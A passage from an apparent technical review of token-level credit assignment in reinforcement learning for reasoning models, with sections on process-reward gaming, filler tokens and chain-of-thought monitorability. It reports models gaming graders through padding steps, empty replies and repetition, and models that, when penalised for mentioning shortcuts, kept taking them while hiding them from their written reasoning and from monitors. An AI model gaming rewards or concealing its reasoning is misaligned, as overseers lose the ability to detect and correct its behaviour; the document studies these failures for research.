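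Most token weights leave the reward for the whole response unchanged, so the model can't increase its reward by writing more of the favoured text. Even without changing the reward, weights that depend on the token written introduce the bias derived earlier. Process reward models, length penalties and penalties on what the reasoning mentions all change the reward itself.

### Padding for step scores

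*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the gaming of process reward models to the way training adds up their scores. The usual method, as in *DeepSeekMath*, credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step onwards, so a response can get a higher total simply by containing more steps that score well.

In a made-up example, a grader gives a score of 0.9 to any step that is true and sensible, including "Let me restate the problem carefully".

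| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and brief | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.9, −0.8, −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, with four padding steps first | 0.9 five times, −0.8, −0.6 | 3.1 | −0.8 |

Four empty sentences make the wrong response score higher than the right one. The grader scored each step correctly, so a more accurate grader would not solve the problem.

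In one training example from *Stop Summation*, the first three steps set out an approach and the next six attempt the solution, with several errors. The table shows the credit for each step before a baseline is subtracted. The last column uses a mild form of the remedy described below.

| Step | Grader's score | Summed credit | Credit that emphasises low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (approach) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
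| 2 (approach) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (approach) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summed credit strongly reinforces the opening of a response and discourages attempting a solution. Models trained this way learned to write about how they would approach a problem without solving it.

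### Crediting the weakest step

The remedy, called PURE, judges a response by its worst step. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the step scores and step $w$ has the lowest, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps before the lowest-scoring one receive the same score because they led to it, while later steps get no credit because they can't change the minimum. Padding the reasoning with extra steps no longer increases the credit, since an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

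Cheng and colleagues approximate this rule by rescaling the scores and then adding them up as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

The lower the temperature $T$, the more the worst step dominates. The table above uses $T = 1$, but the training runs used 0.1. At 0.1, the first five steps in the example would each get about −0.66, the next two about −0.58 and the last two almost zero, so the three sound opening steps would be penalized as much as the first error. PURE's resistance to padding comes partly from losing much of the detail that step scores were meant to supply.

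Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs with summed credit collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, their average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. PURE raised the average to 49.3% using step scores alone, compared with 48.3% for training on checked answers alone. Runs that used step scores reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as the checked-answer run in about 30% as many training steps.

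### The gaming that remains

PURE delayed gaming but did not prevent it. At step 270 of the run without checked answers, accuracy fell sharply while step scores kept rising, and the same happened in every experiment that relied on the grader alone. The models had begun to write replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The grader scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it rated these replies as acceptable steps even though no solution followed. Taking the minimum step score does not prevent this, because a response that attempts no solution has no low-scoring step.

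The baseline led to a third kind of gaming. Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average score for each step, so responses with more steps lost more, and the model learned to put its whole response into one very long step.

Training worked best when about 800 of the 8,000 problems had reference answers to check against. It stayed stable, and the average score reached 53.3%. Most of the five-point lead over using checked answers alone comes from AMC 2023, where the model solved 33 of 40 problems instead of 24, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The evidence for stability is stronger, and it is consistent with DeepSeek's and ByteDance's decisions to rely on checked answers.

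Even a checker can reward the wrong text. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores while still checking a tenth of the answers. From training step 361, some responses that the checker marked right were long and highly repetitive, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these responses no reward barely helped, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detection software missed.

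Gaming of this kind leaves traces in the training logs. The clearest sign is that the grader's score rises while accuracy on checked answers falls. Sudden changes in the number of steps, the share of responses that hit the length limit, or the amount of repetition in *correct* responses are also worth checking. In the run that collapsed at step 365, wrong responses had been longer and more repetitive for a long time without doing harm.

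However, a model that writes more of a rewarded pattern may be reasoning better rather than just exploiting the reward. Cheng and colleagues note that learning to backtrack and verify can improve reasoning. A pattern helps if accuracy rises when the model uses it more often.

### Tokens that work without saying anything

Length penalties and token weights that discourage filler may remove useful computation, because even a token with no content gives the model another pass through its network.

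In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small models on artificial problems, such as checking whether any three items in a list add up to zero. After writing a row of dots, the models solved problems that they could not solve when answering immediately. But learning to use the dots was difficult and required detailed supervision, so it was unclear whether ordinary language models would do the same. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, Greenblatt (2025) found that some newer models answer mathematics questions better after filler, even with no written reasoning.

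The model appears to use punctuation differently, as a place to store context. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev et al., 2025) found that the internal states at commas, articles and similar small words hold a surprising amount of information about the preceding text. Deleting these tokens from prompts lowered scores on exam questions and on a long-document test. This fits FlowTracer's results, where most of the gain came from giving extra credit to punctuation and other delimiters.

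Commas add little content, but a model may still use them to store context, so it may be a mistake to treat them as filler. Tests that delete commas from a prompt may overstate the harm of penalizing them, because a model trained to write fewer commas can learn to store context elsewhere. Penalties on filler might remove computation that a model can't replace, but the evidence doesn't show that they do.

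### Suppressing "Wait"

Two experiments that blocked hesitation words got conflicting results. Qian and colleagues stopped models from writing the words that their mutual-information measure had picked out, such as "Wait" and "Hmm", and accuracy fell markedly. Blocking the same number of other tokens had little effect. But in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025), Wang, Feng and colleagues blocked similar words in five families of reasoning models and shortened the reasoning by up to 27–51% without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

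Simple arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose a model's first answer is wrong with probability $e$. A check corrects a wrong answer with probability $f$ and spoils a right one with probability $b$. Checking then raises accuracy only if

$$e f > (1-e)\, b$$

In the invented trace, $e$ is 0.1, $f$ is about 0.27 and $b$ is 0.4, so each check gains 0.03 correct answers on average and loses 0.36. Banning "Wait" would raise this model's accuracy from 80% to 90%. A model that checks better might correct 60% of its wrong answers and spoil 1% of its right ones. Checking every time would raise that model's accuracy from 90% to 95%, or from 50% to about 80% on problems where half its first answers are wrong. The same ban can therefore help one model and hurt another, most of all on the problems the second model finds hardest.

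A model barred from using a word can also still check its work by starting with another phrase, such as "Let me verify", which may be why some models lost so little. Training against hesitation, however, can discourage checking in whatever words the model uses. The collapse in TokenProbe's failed fine-tuning experiment, where the filter had removed most self-correction phrases, may be an example.

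*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares a penalty on whole responses with SWAP, which combines a stepwise penalty like the one described earlier with step rewards for progress. The whole-response penalty shortened responses quickly, but accuracy stayed noticeably lower than with SWAP, which the paper takes as a sign that such penalties compress reasoning indiscriminately. However, SWAP's step rewards could also explain the difference. A version with those rewards and no length penalty came close to SWAP's accuracy, but its responses were much longer. This suggests that the step rewards may account for most of SWAP's accuracy and that the penalty may mainly shorten its responses.

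An average over many problems can hide the loss of useful checks. A more sensitive test separates problems by difficulty and counts how often a check changes a wrong answer to a right one and how often it does the reverse. If training removes both kinds of change equally, the labels are not separating useful checks from wasteful ones.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

People and software can also inspect reasoning traces for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to pass the grader without doing the task. A training signal applied to these traces can change them without changing the behaviour.

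Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

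The change in wording would have been misleading by itself. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features that indicate them did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start (11 silent and 89 open) there were 126 by the end (46 silent and 80 open). On that assumption, open shortcuts fell by about 10% and silent ones roughly quadrupled, but a monitor that searched for telltale words would have recorded a 61% improvement.

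Google's evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, and the number of shortcuts is an estimate. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions, rather than continued training alone. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

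### Why the penalty hides the act

The penalty a model incurs for mentioning shortcuts can fall because the model may have stopped taking them or may have only stopped mentioning them. Suppose honest work succeeds 40% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and a shortcut mentioned in the reasoning incurs a penalty of 0.7.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
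| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 |

If the model mentions nearly all its shortcuts at first, most of them earn less reward than honest work, so training reduces them and the penalty appears to be working. But when the model happens to take a shortcut without mentioning it, it earns the highest reward, so with enough training, unmentioned shortcuts become more common.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used one language model to inspect another's reasoning in coding tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs, and GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini. The researchers then added the monitor's verdict to the training reward. Light training produced more capable and better-behaved models, but with more training, the models kept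 cheating and stopped revealing their intentions in their reasoning.

Finer credit assignment could make this worse. A penalty on the reward of the whole response discourages both the shortcut and the words that mention it. If a token label limits the penalty to those words, however, the shortcut keeps its full credit for passing the test. None of the experiments above compares these two cases, but this reasoning suggests not applying such a penalty to individual words.

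Two monitors can reveal this distortion if one checks only the model's actions and the other checks only its written reasoning. If mentions of shortcuts fall much faster than the shortcuts themselves, training has changed the written reasoning more than the behaviour.

### Length penalties and monitorability

A length penalty may remove revealing parts of the reasoning, even though it does not target them. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. For reasoning traces, this depends in practice on whether a monitor that reads the trace can find out what influenced the answer.

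Results on whether length penalties reduce monitorability are mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that they would, and confirmed this on toy tasks by penalizing reasoning above a fixed length. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) penalized the number of words and found no consistent effect, although their models began to reason in Chinese when exploiting the reward, which makes the reasoning harder for many people to read.

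In a broader test, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using three methods to control response length. ThinkPrune cuts responses off at a fixed limit, L1 gives the model a target length in the prompt, and a group penalty rewards correct responses for being shorter than others to the same problem. They used three target lengths for L1, which brought the total to 15 trained versions.

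The monitorability test used questions with added information that could sway the answer, such as the user's political views or a claim that most doctors would choose a particular diagnosis. A second model, the monitor, read only the reasoning and judged whether this information had influenced the answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the monitor catches a real influence with how often it correctly reports none.

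When the user's views were the influence, no trained version scored more than 0.08 below its original model, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. Very short traces still began by summarising what the user believed. With the misleading medical claims, most versions' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but the shortest target length, 512 tokens, lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

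The loss followed the amount of compression more closely than the final length. Olmo3-7B, trained to the shortest target, scored 0.49 even though it wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, which scored 0.83. A developer would therefore learn more from comparing the length of a model's reasoning with its earlier length than from setting a minimum number of tokens.

In some heavily compressed traces, the misleading claim no longer appeared. With Qwen3-8B, the monitor classified 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer as ignoring the claim, compared with 6% before training. Other traces still included the claim, but only as confirmation of a conclusion that the model had supposedly reached by itself. With Qwen3-4B, these cases rose from 11% to 37%.

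### A record that predicts less

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by testing whether the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. A predictor model guesses those answers first without the reasoning and then with it. If its accuracy is $a_{\text{no}}$ without and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with, the score is

$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

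If accuracy rises from 60% to 72%, for example, the reasoning has supplied 12 of a possible 40 points, and the score is 30%.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 versions. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by around 70% and lowered its faithfulness score from 38.4% to about 21%. The other four versions show that this drop is avoidable. For example, the group penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its faithfulness score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

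Most of the drop in score came from changes in the model's answers rather than omissions in its reasoning. Before training, Olmo3-7B decided whether a patient had diabetes almost entirely by glucose level. It answered yes for every patient in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the rest. After training with a medium target length, it answered yes for 91% of patients in the diabetic range, about half of those in the prediabetic range and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still named glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, so its score on this task dropped from 76.7% to 11.8%.

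Across all 15 versions, the change in faithfulness correlated strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) and only weakly with the change in length (0.46). Checking consistency across several sampled answers to the same question therefore gives an early warning of declining faithfulness without a monitor.

These results concern pressure on all tokens alike. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test a penalty on tokens labelled insignificant, which could be better or worse for monitorability. It could be worse because labels based on usefulness to the answer may not protect text that is useful only to a reader. For example, a monitor needs to see "The user seems to favour tax credits", but the sentence contains no number or formula and isn't needed to reach an answer, so a scorer like the one BINGO uses might class much of it as filler.

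### When accuracy no longer protects the record

Outcome rewards preserve written reasoning as long as the model needs it to get the right answer. If dropping a calculation from the trace leads to a wrong answer, training restores the calculation. This effect weakens as models learn to do more of the reasoning without writing it down.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes reading an agent's reasoning and actions as a typical way for one AI system to monitor another. In the accompanying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take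 a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was an estimated 6 minutes.

A length penalty on such a model could remove the written reasoning for many problems without reducing accuracy, so it would look like a complete success by the usual measures.

Reinforcement learning can affect the written record of a model's reasoning even when the reward does not score that text. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI models during development. They found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's ability to control the content of its reasoning, while better base models and some architectural changes improve its ability to reason without writing the steps down. They call measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but still expect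 monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable.

Some evidence is reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) reported that this kind of control was low across leading reasoning models, though Vincent Cheng points to Gemini 3.1 Pro as an exception with much stronger control. A model's ability to control the text also doesn't show that it uses that ability. Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe earlier work in which training on outcomes alone made reasoning more faithful at first, before the improvement leveled off.

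### Rewarding an informative record

Where training has made the reasoning less informative, further training may be able to reverse the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a final stage of training that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's own output, so reading the reasoning should make the output easier to predict. The method needs no labelled examples. It also needs no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular one.

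They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. On models with undamaged reasoning, the method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

This reward still depends on the trace's content, so it needs the same checks as any other reward for content. A trace can be highly informative about the output by stating it in advance, without explaining it. Monitors did benefit in these tests, which suggests that the models learned to do more than state the output early, but longer training might change the result.

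Reweighting an outcome-based advantage doesn't directly reward padding or penalize admitting a shortcut. But when a shortcut passes the checker, the response counts as correct, and a method that finds the decisive tokens will reinforce the shortcut more strongly. Token weights also change how often a model expresses hesitation, how varied its wording is and how long it writes, which could all affect what a monitor can learn from the reasoning. The experiments on token weights described earlier measured accuracy, length and variety. Applying the tests that Lewis-Lim and colleagues used to models trained with and without token weights would show whether the weights also affect how reliably the reasoning records how a model reached its answer.

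## Testing whether the labels and the gains are real

A token-credit method can fail because its labels miss the tokens that affect the answer. Its labels can also be good but do nothing for training, so that the reported gain comes from something else. Testing the labels first saves compute. Matteson spent under $10 on rented processors for all his token-credit measurements, while one full training run in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* took 576 processor-hours.

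### Measure the noise before judging the labels

The best way to check a token's label is to compare it with the measured effect of changing the token, but that measurement is also noisy. Repeating it on the same tokens shows how much it varies. Two runs with the same random seeds differ only because of the rounding errors that Matteson measured, while runs with different seeds also differ because they sample different continuations.

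The agreement between repeated measurements limits how well any label can correlate with them. If two independent measurements of the same tokens correlate at 0.25, even perfect labels would correlate with either one at only √0.25 = 0.5. A label that reaches 0.4 is therefore close to the best possible result, although 0.4 looks weak by itself.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that software noise changes a token's probability most between repeated runs when that probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when it is near 0 or 1. Most methods look for significant tokens in that middle range. More continuations per token make the results more repeatable. When Matteson used 16 instead of four, on fewer problems, the overlap between the lists of high-credit tokens from two identical runs rose from 84% to 96%. He recommends that every such study report this overlap, which takes one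 extra batch.

### Compare the labels with interventions

Measuring one token precisely takes thousands of continuations, but comparing groups of tokens takes far fewer per token. Suppose a tester picks 200 tokens that a method labels significant and 200 random tokens from the same responses. At each position, the model writes 64 continuations after the original token and 64 after a likely alternative. The standard error is up to 0.09 for one token, which is too large to judge that token, but about 0.006 for the average of 200 tokens.

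To gauge the size of the effects, the tester can measure each token twice with fresh seeds and multiply the two results. The products average zero for tokens with no effect and 0.04 for tokens with an effect of 0.2. Averaging the absolute values of the effects would overstate their size, because with a standard error of 0.09, a token that does nothing will appear to have an effect of about 0.07 on average. The whole test needs 102,400 continuations, about 2% of the number of rollouts in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

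Even if the labelled tokens have larger effects, the label may just be picking out numbers, or tokens near the end of the response. To check, the tester can pair each labelled token with an unlabelled one of the same type from the same tenth of the response. If the two tokens in each pair have similar effects, a simple rule based on type and position would work as well as the label. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* defines random training masks that match token type or position. Several labels described earlier need this check, including GRAIL's, which peak at both ends of a response, and FlowTracer's, which often fall on punctuation.

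A label could also look useful merely because it avoids tokens that contribute little to the update. In the same paper, training on the 20% of tokens with the largest contributions gradually improved the model, while training on the 20% with the smallest left accuracy near zero.

### Control runs for the training

The controls below test whether training needs the labels. Suppose a method gives four tokens weights of 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Each control keeps some properties of those weights and removes others.

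| Control | Weights | What it rules out if the learned weights do better |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, same mean | 1, 1, 1, 1 | The gain comes only from a change in the average weight |
| Random | 0.3, 1.9, 1.1, 0.7 | Any uneven weights would help |
| Shuffled | 0.8, 0.4, 1.6, 1.2 | The spread of the weights explains the gain |
| Inverted | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 | The opposite ranking would work as well |

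Shuffling the weights across tokens is the strictest test of the labels, because it keeps the same weights and changes only which tokens receive them. The equivalent for a hard mask is to train on a random subset of the same size. Training on a random 20% of tokens came close to matching training on all of them. BINGO's ablation had no such control.

To show that they help, learned weights must beat uniform weights as well as inverted ones. Inverted weights may harm training, in which case the learned weights would beat them even if the learned weights had no effect. In the masking experiments, the learned weights beat uniform ones by only about a point.

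The uniform control should match the average weight separately for right and wrong answers, because a change in the balance between rewards and penalties can alter training even if the labels carry no information. Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels a constant change in the size of all updates, but not a change in this balance.

### A worked example: GAW-PO

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, ran two of these controls on a method for preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. It penalises every token of the rejected response, including correct ones. GAW-PO reduces the penalty on tokens whose gradients point the same way as those of preferred responses, because penalising them would undo what the model should learn:

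$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

Here $s_t$ is the alignment between the gradients and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly DPO keeps the model near its starting point. Standard DPO lost almost all its performance at $\beta = 0.002$, which constrains the model very weakly. Two controls used the same $\beta$. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the mean of the learned weights, and the other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1. The table shows accuracy over three runs.

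| Benchmarks | Learned weights (%) | Uniform weights (%) | Random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 75.35 | 62.40 | 53.88 |
| The other ten | 45.07 | 44.07 | 43.51 |
| The four in mathematics | 30.8 | 31.0 | 31.0 |

Learned weights beat uniform weights by 2.09 points and random weights by 3.36. But uniform weights, which carry no information about individual tokens, produced almost three-quarters of the learned weights' improvement over the model's starting score of 39.86%. Comparing learned weights only with standard DPO would have made the labels appear responsible for the whole improvement.

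More than half of GAW-PO's lead over uniform weights comes from HumanEval+, and that score seems fragile. A variant that compared tokens with two groups of preferred responses, instead of one overall average, scored 63.0% on HumanEval+, close to the uniform control. Variants with four and eight groups scored about 75.6%. In mathematics, the labels made no measurable difference.

The random control was also somewhat unfair, because its weights ranged from 0 to 1 and so added more noise than the learned weights, which the formula limits to between 0.27 and 0.73. Shuffling the learned weights would have avoided this problem, but Dutulescu and colleagues did not run a shuffled or an inverted control.

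### Equal computation and tuned baselines

Computing GAW-PO's weights took about 63 processor-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, so a single run uses about 2.6 times the computation of standard DPO, though several runs can share the same weights. In reinforcement learning, a fair baseline would use the extra computation for more rollouts or more training steps. According to Zhang, no paper has systematically tested whether a fixed amount of computation gives better results with many rollouts and uniform credit or with fewer rollouts and finer credit.

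The baseline also needs the same tuning as the new method. In their main comparison, Dutulescu and colleagues trained GAW-PO with five times the learning rate of standard DPO, so part of its 0.97-point lead could come from the higher rate. They used equal rates when they varied $\beta$.

Choosing settings by their test scores creates a gain from noise alone. If three settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best of the three will score about 1.7 points too high on average. Choosing settings on separate problems removes this bias.

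### How much an AIME score can vary

AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model answers each problem once and gets 33% right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.33 \times 0.67}{30}} \approx 0.086$$

or 8.6 points. For the difference between two models tested on separate sets of problems, it is about 12 points, so a gap would have to be about 24 points to pass the usual 95% test.

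Repeating the test on the same problems gives a smaller spread than the formula does, because a model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 ten times on AIME 2024. It averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, compared with 8.3 from the formula. Averaging ten runs reduces the 4.8 points to 1.5 but leaves an error of about 6.7 points from the choice of problems. Two models tested on the same problems share much of that error, so comparing them problem by problem is more precise than comparing their averages as if they came from separate tests.

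Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs can lead to different conclusions. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points, so the two models being compared need the same hardware and equally careful tuning.

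Many published gains shrank when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models under the same conditions. The table gives the accuracy of some of these models, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, before further training | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
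| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before further training | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 ± 0.4 |

The retest did not reproduce the gains of 10–15% reported for the Open-RS models on several benchmarks. DeepScaleR's gains held up on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Oat-Zero and LIMR clearly improved on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 but not on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the older tests.

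A length limit can also create a false gain for a method that only shortens responses, as the BINGO and TokenProbe results showed. Studies should report how many of each model's responses reach the limit, then repeat the test with a limit that almost no responses reach.

### Repeat the training as well as the test

Testing one trained model ten times doesn't show how a new training run with another random seed would turn out. Three of the eight explorer runs roughly doubled the AIME score and the rest collapsed, so a team that trained only once could have seen either result.

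*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which trains models to reason in Greek, estimates how many training runs a reliable comparison needs. Detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version, and detecting 3.2 points would take about 40. This implies a standard deviation of about 5 points between random seeds, assuming the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect. On a 35-billion-parameter model, results varied more between seeds than they did with any change to the data or training recipe that the study tested. That model activates only some of its parameters for each token, which may increase the variation.

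Many of the gains from token weights are smaller than 3.2 points. Averaging over several benchmarks can reduce the noise, so detecting such gains doesn't always take 40 runs, but a single run of each version is rarely enough.

### Gains from random rewards

Even a large, repeatable gain may have little to do with how tokens are credited. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward checking, describes experiments that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

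Clipping is one possible cause of the gains from random rewards. Random rewards should raise a token's probability as often as they lower it, but clipping can break this balance. For a token with probability 0.9, the clipping limits are 0.72 and 1.08. Its probability can fall to the lower limit but can't reach the upper one, because no probability exceeds 1. Clipping therefore stops some decreases and no increases, so the model does more of what it already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes code-style reasoning, which may help it on mathematics.

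The test problems may also have been in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards make the model retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

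A third account attributes the gains to the strength of the model, because the bias from clipping is too small to explain them and some non-Qwen models improve too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested part of this account by training two checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model on identical responses with identical random rewards. One improved more on average than the other, so the difference can't come from which responses happened to earn a reward. Prompts of random tokens with no hint of a task led to little improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites experiments in which random rewards failed to improve reasoning consistently and sometimes made it worse, and the cause of the gains remains unsettled.

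Several results described earlier also come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including PURE's and the comparison of uncertain tokens in right and wrong answers. Those studies compared methods on the same model, so the effect of random rewards can't directly explain their results. But a token weight that changes how often clipping occurs, or speeds up training, could bring out the same existing abilities sooner.

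One way to test whether the token labels improve credit assignment is to keep the token weights but replace the checker's verdicts with coin flips. No label can assign correct credit for a random outcome, so if the weighted run still beats the uniform one, at least part of the method's advantage comes from something other than better credit assignment. The study should also include a model from another family and problems published after the models' training data ended.

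### What papers disclose

Zhang checked how 42 papers on credit assignment reported their experiments. The papers were not a random sample of the field, and a detail missing from a paper doesn't mean that its method fails.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with credit for the whole response or task | 40 |
| An ablation of the credit method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both sides | 19 |
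| The added computation, as a direct measurement | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty at all | 21 |

Nearly every paper shows that removing its credit method lowers the score, but only one of the 15 papers on reasoning and nine of the 27 on agents and groups of agents report repeated training runs. Few therefore show that the drop is larger than the variation between runs.

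Zhang also proposes a card on which authors state what their credit values measure and what evidence would refute that claim. The table fills in the card's six fields for VinePPO, which samples continuations after each reasoning step.

| Field | Entry for VinePPO |
|---|---|
| Unit and comparison | One reasoning step, compared with what the model would write on average from the same point |
| State before the step | The text so far, fed back into the model |
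| Source of the evidence | New continuations, nine from each point by default |
| What happens afterwards | The current model finishes the solution and a program checks the answer |
| Uncertainty | A standard error of up to 0.24 for one step's credit |
| Use in training | Replaces the advantage from PPO's critic |

Anyone filling in the card for an entropy-based method would have to state that they ran no intervention. The card makes it harder to present an entropy score as a measured effect, but it can't show whether the score is any good. No independent authors or reviewers have tested the card yet.

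### Beyond small open models and mathematics

Most experiments on token labels used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, many of them Qwen models. The controls in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* cover only Qwen models and mathematics. Matteson measured noise on grade-school problems, using models of up to about 7 billion parameters. None of the studies described here reports a similar test on much larger models, though the leading AI companies may have run some.

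Results outside mathematics vary too much to assume that a label will transfer. Masking weights didn't help on code, and the advantage of high-entropy tokens nearly vanished on problems with images. By contrast, GAW-PO's labels helped on code but not on mathematics, though it used preference pairs instead of checked answers.

Agents are harder to test because restoring the text doesn't restore a website or a set of files. A tester has to save the whole environment at each decision and restart every branch from that copy. On tasks that no program can check, even interventions lack a firm standard for correctness, because another model or a person has to judge each continuation.
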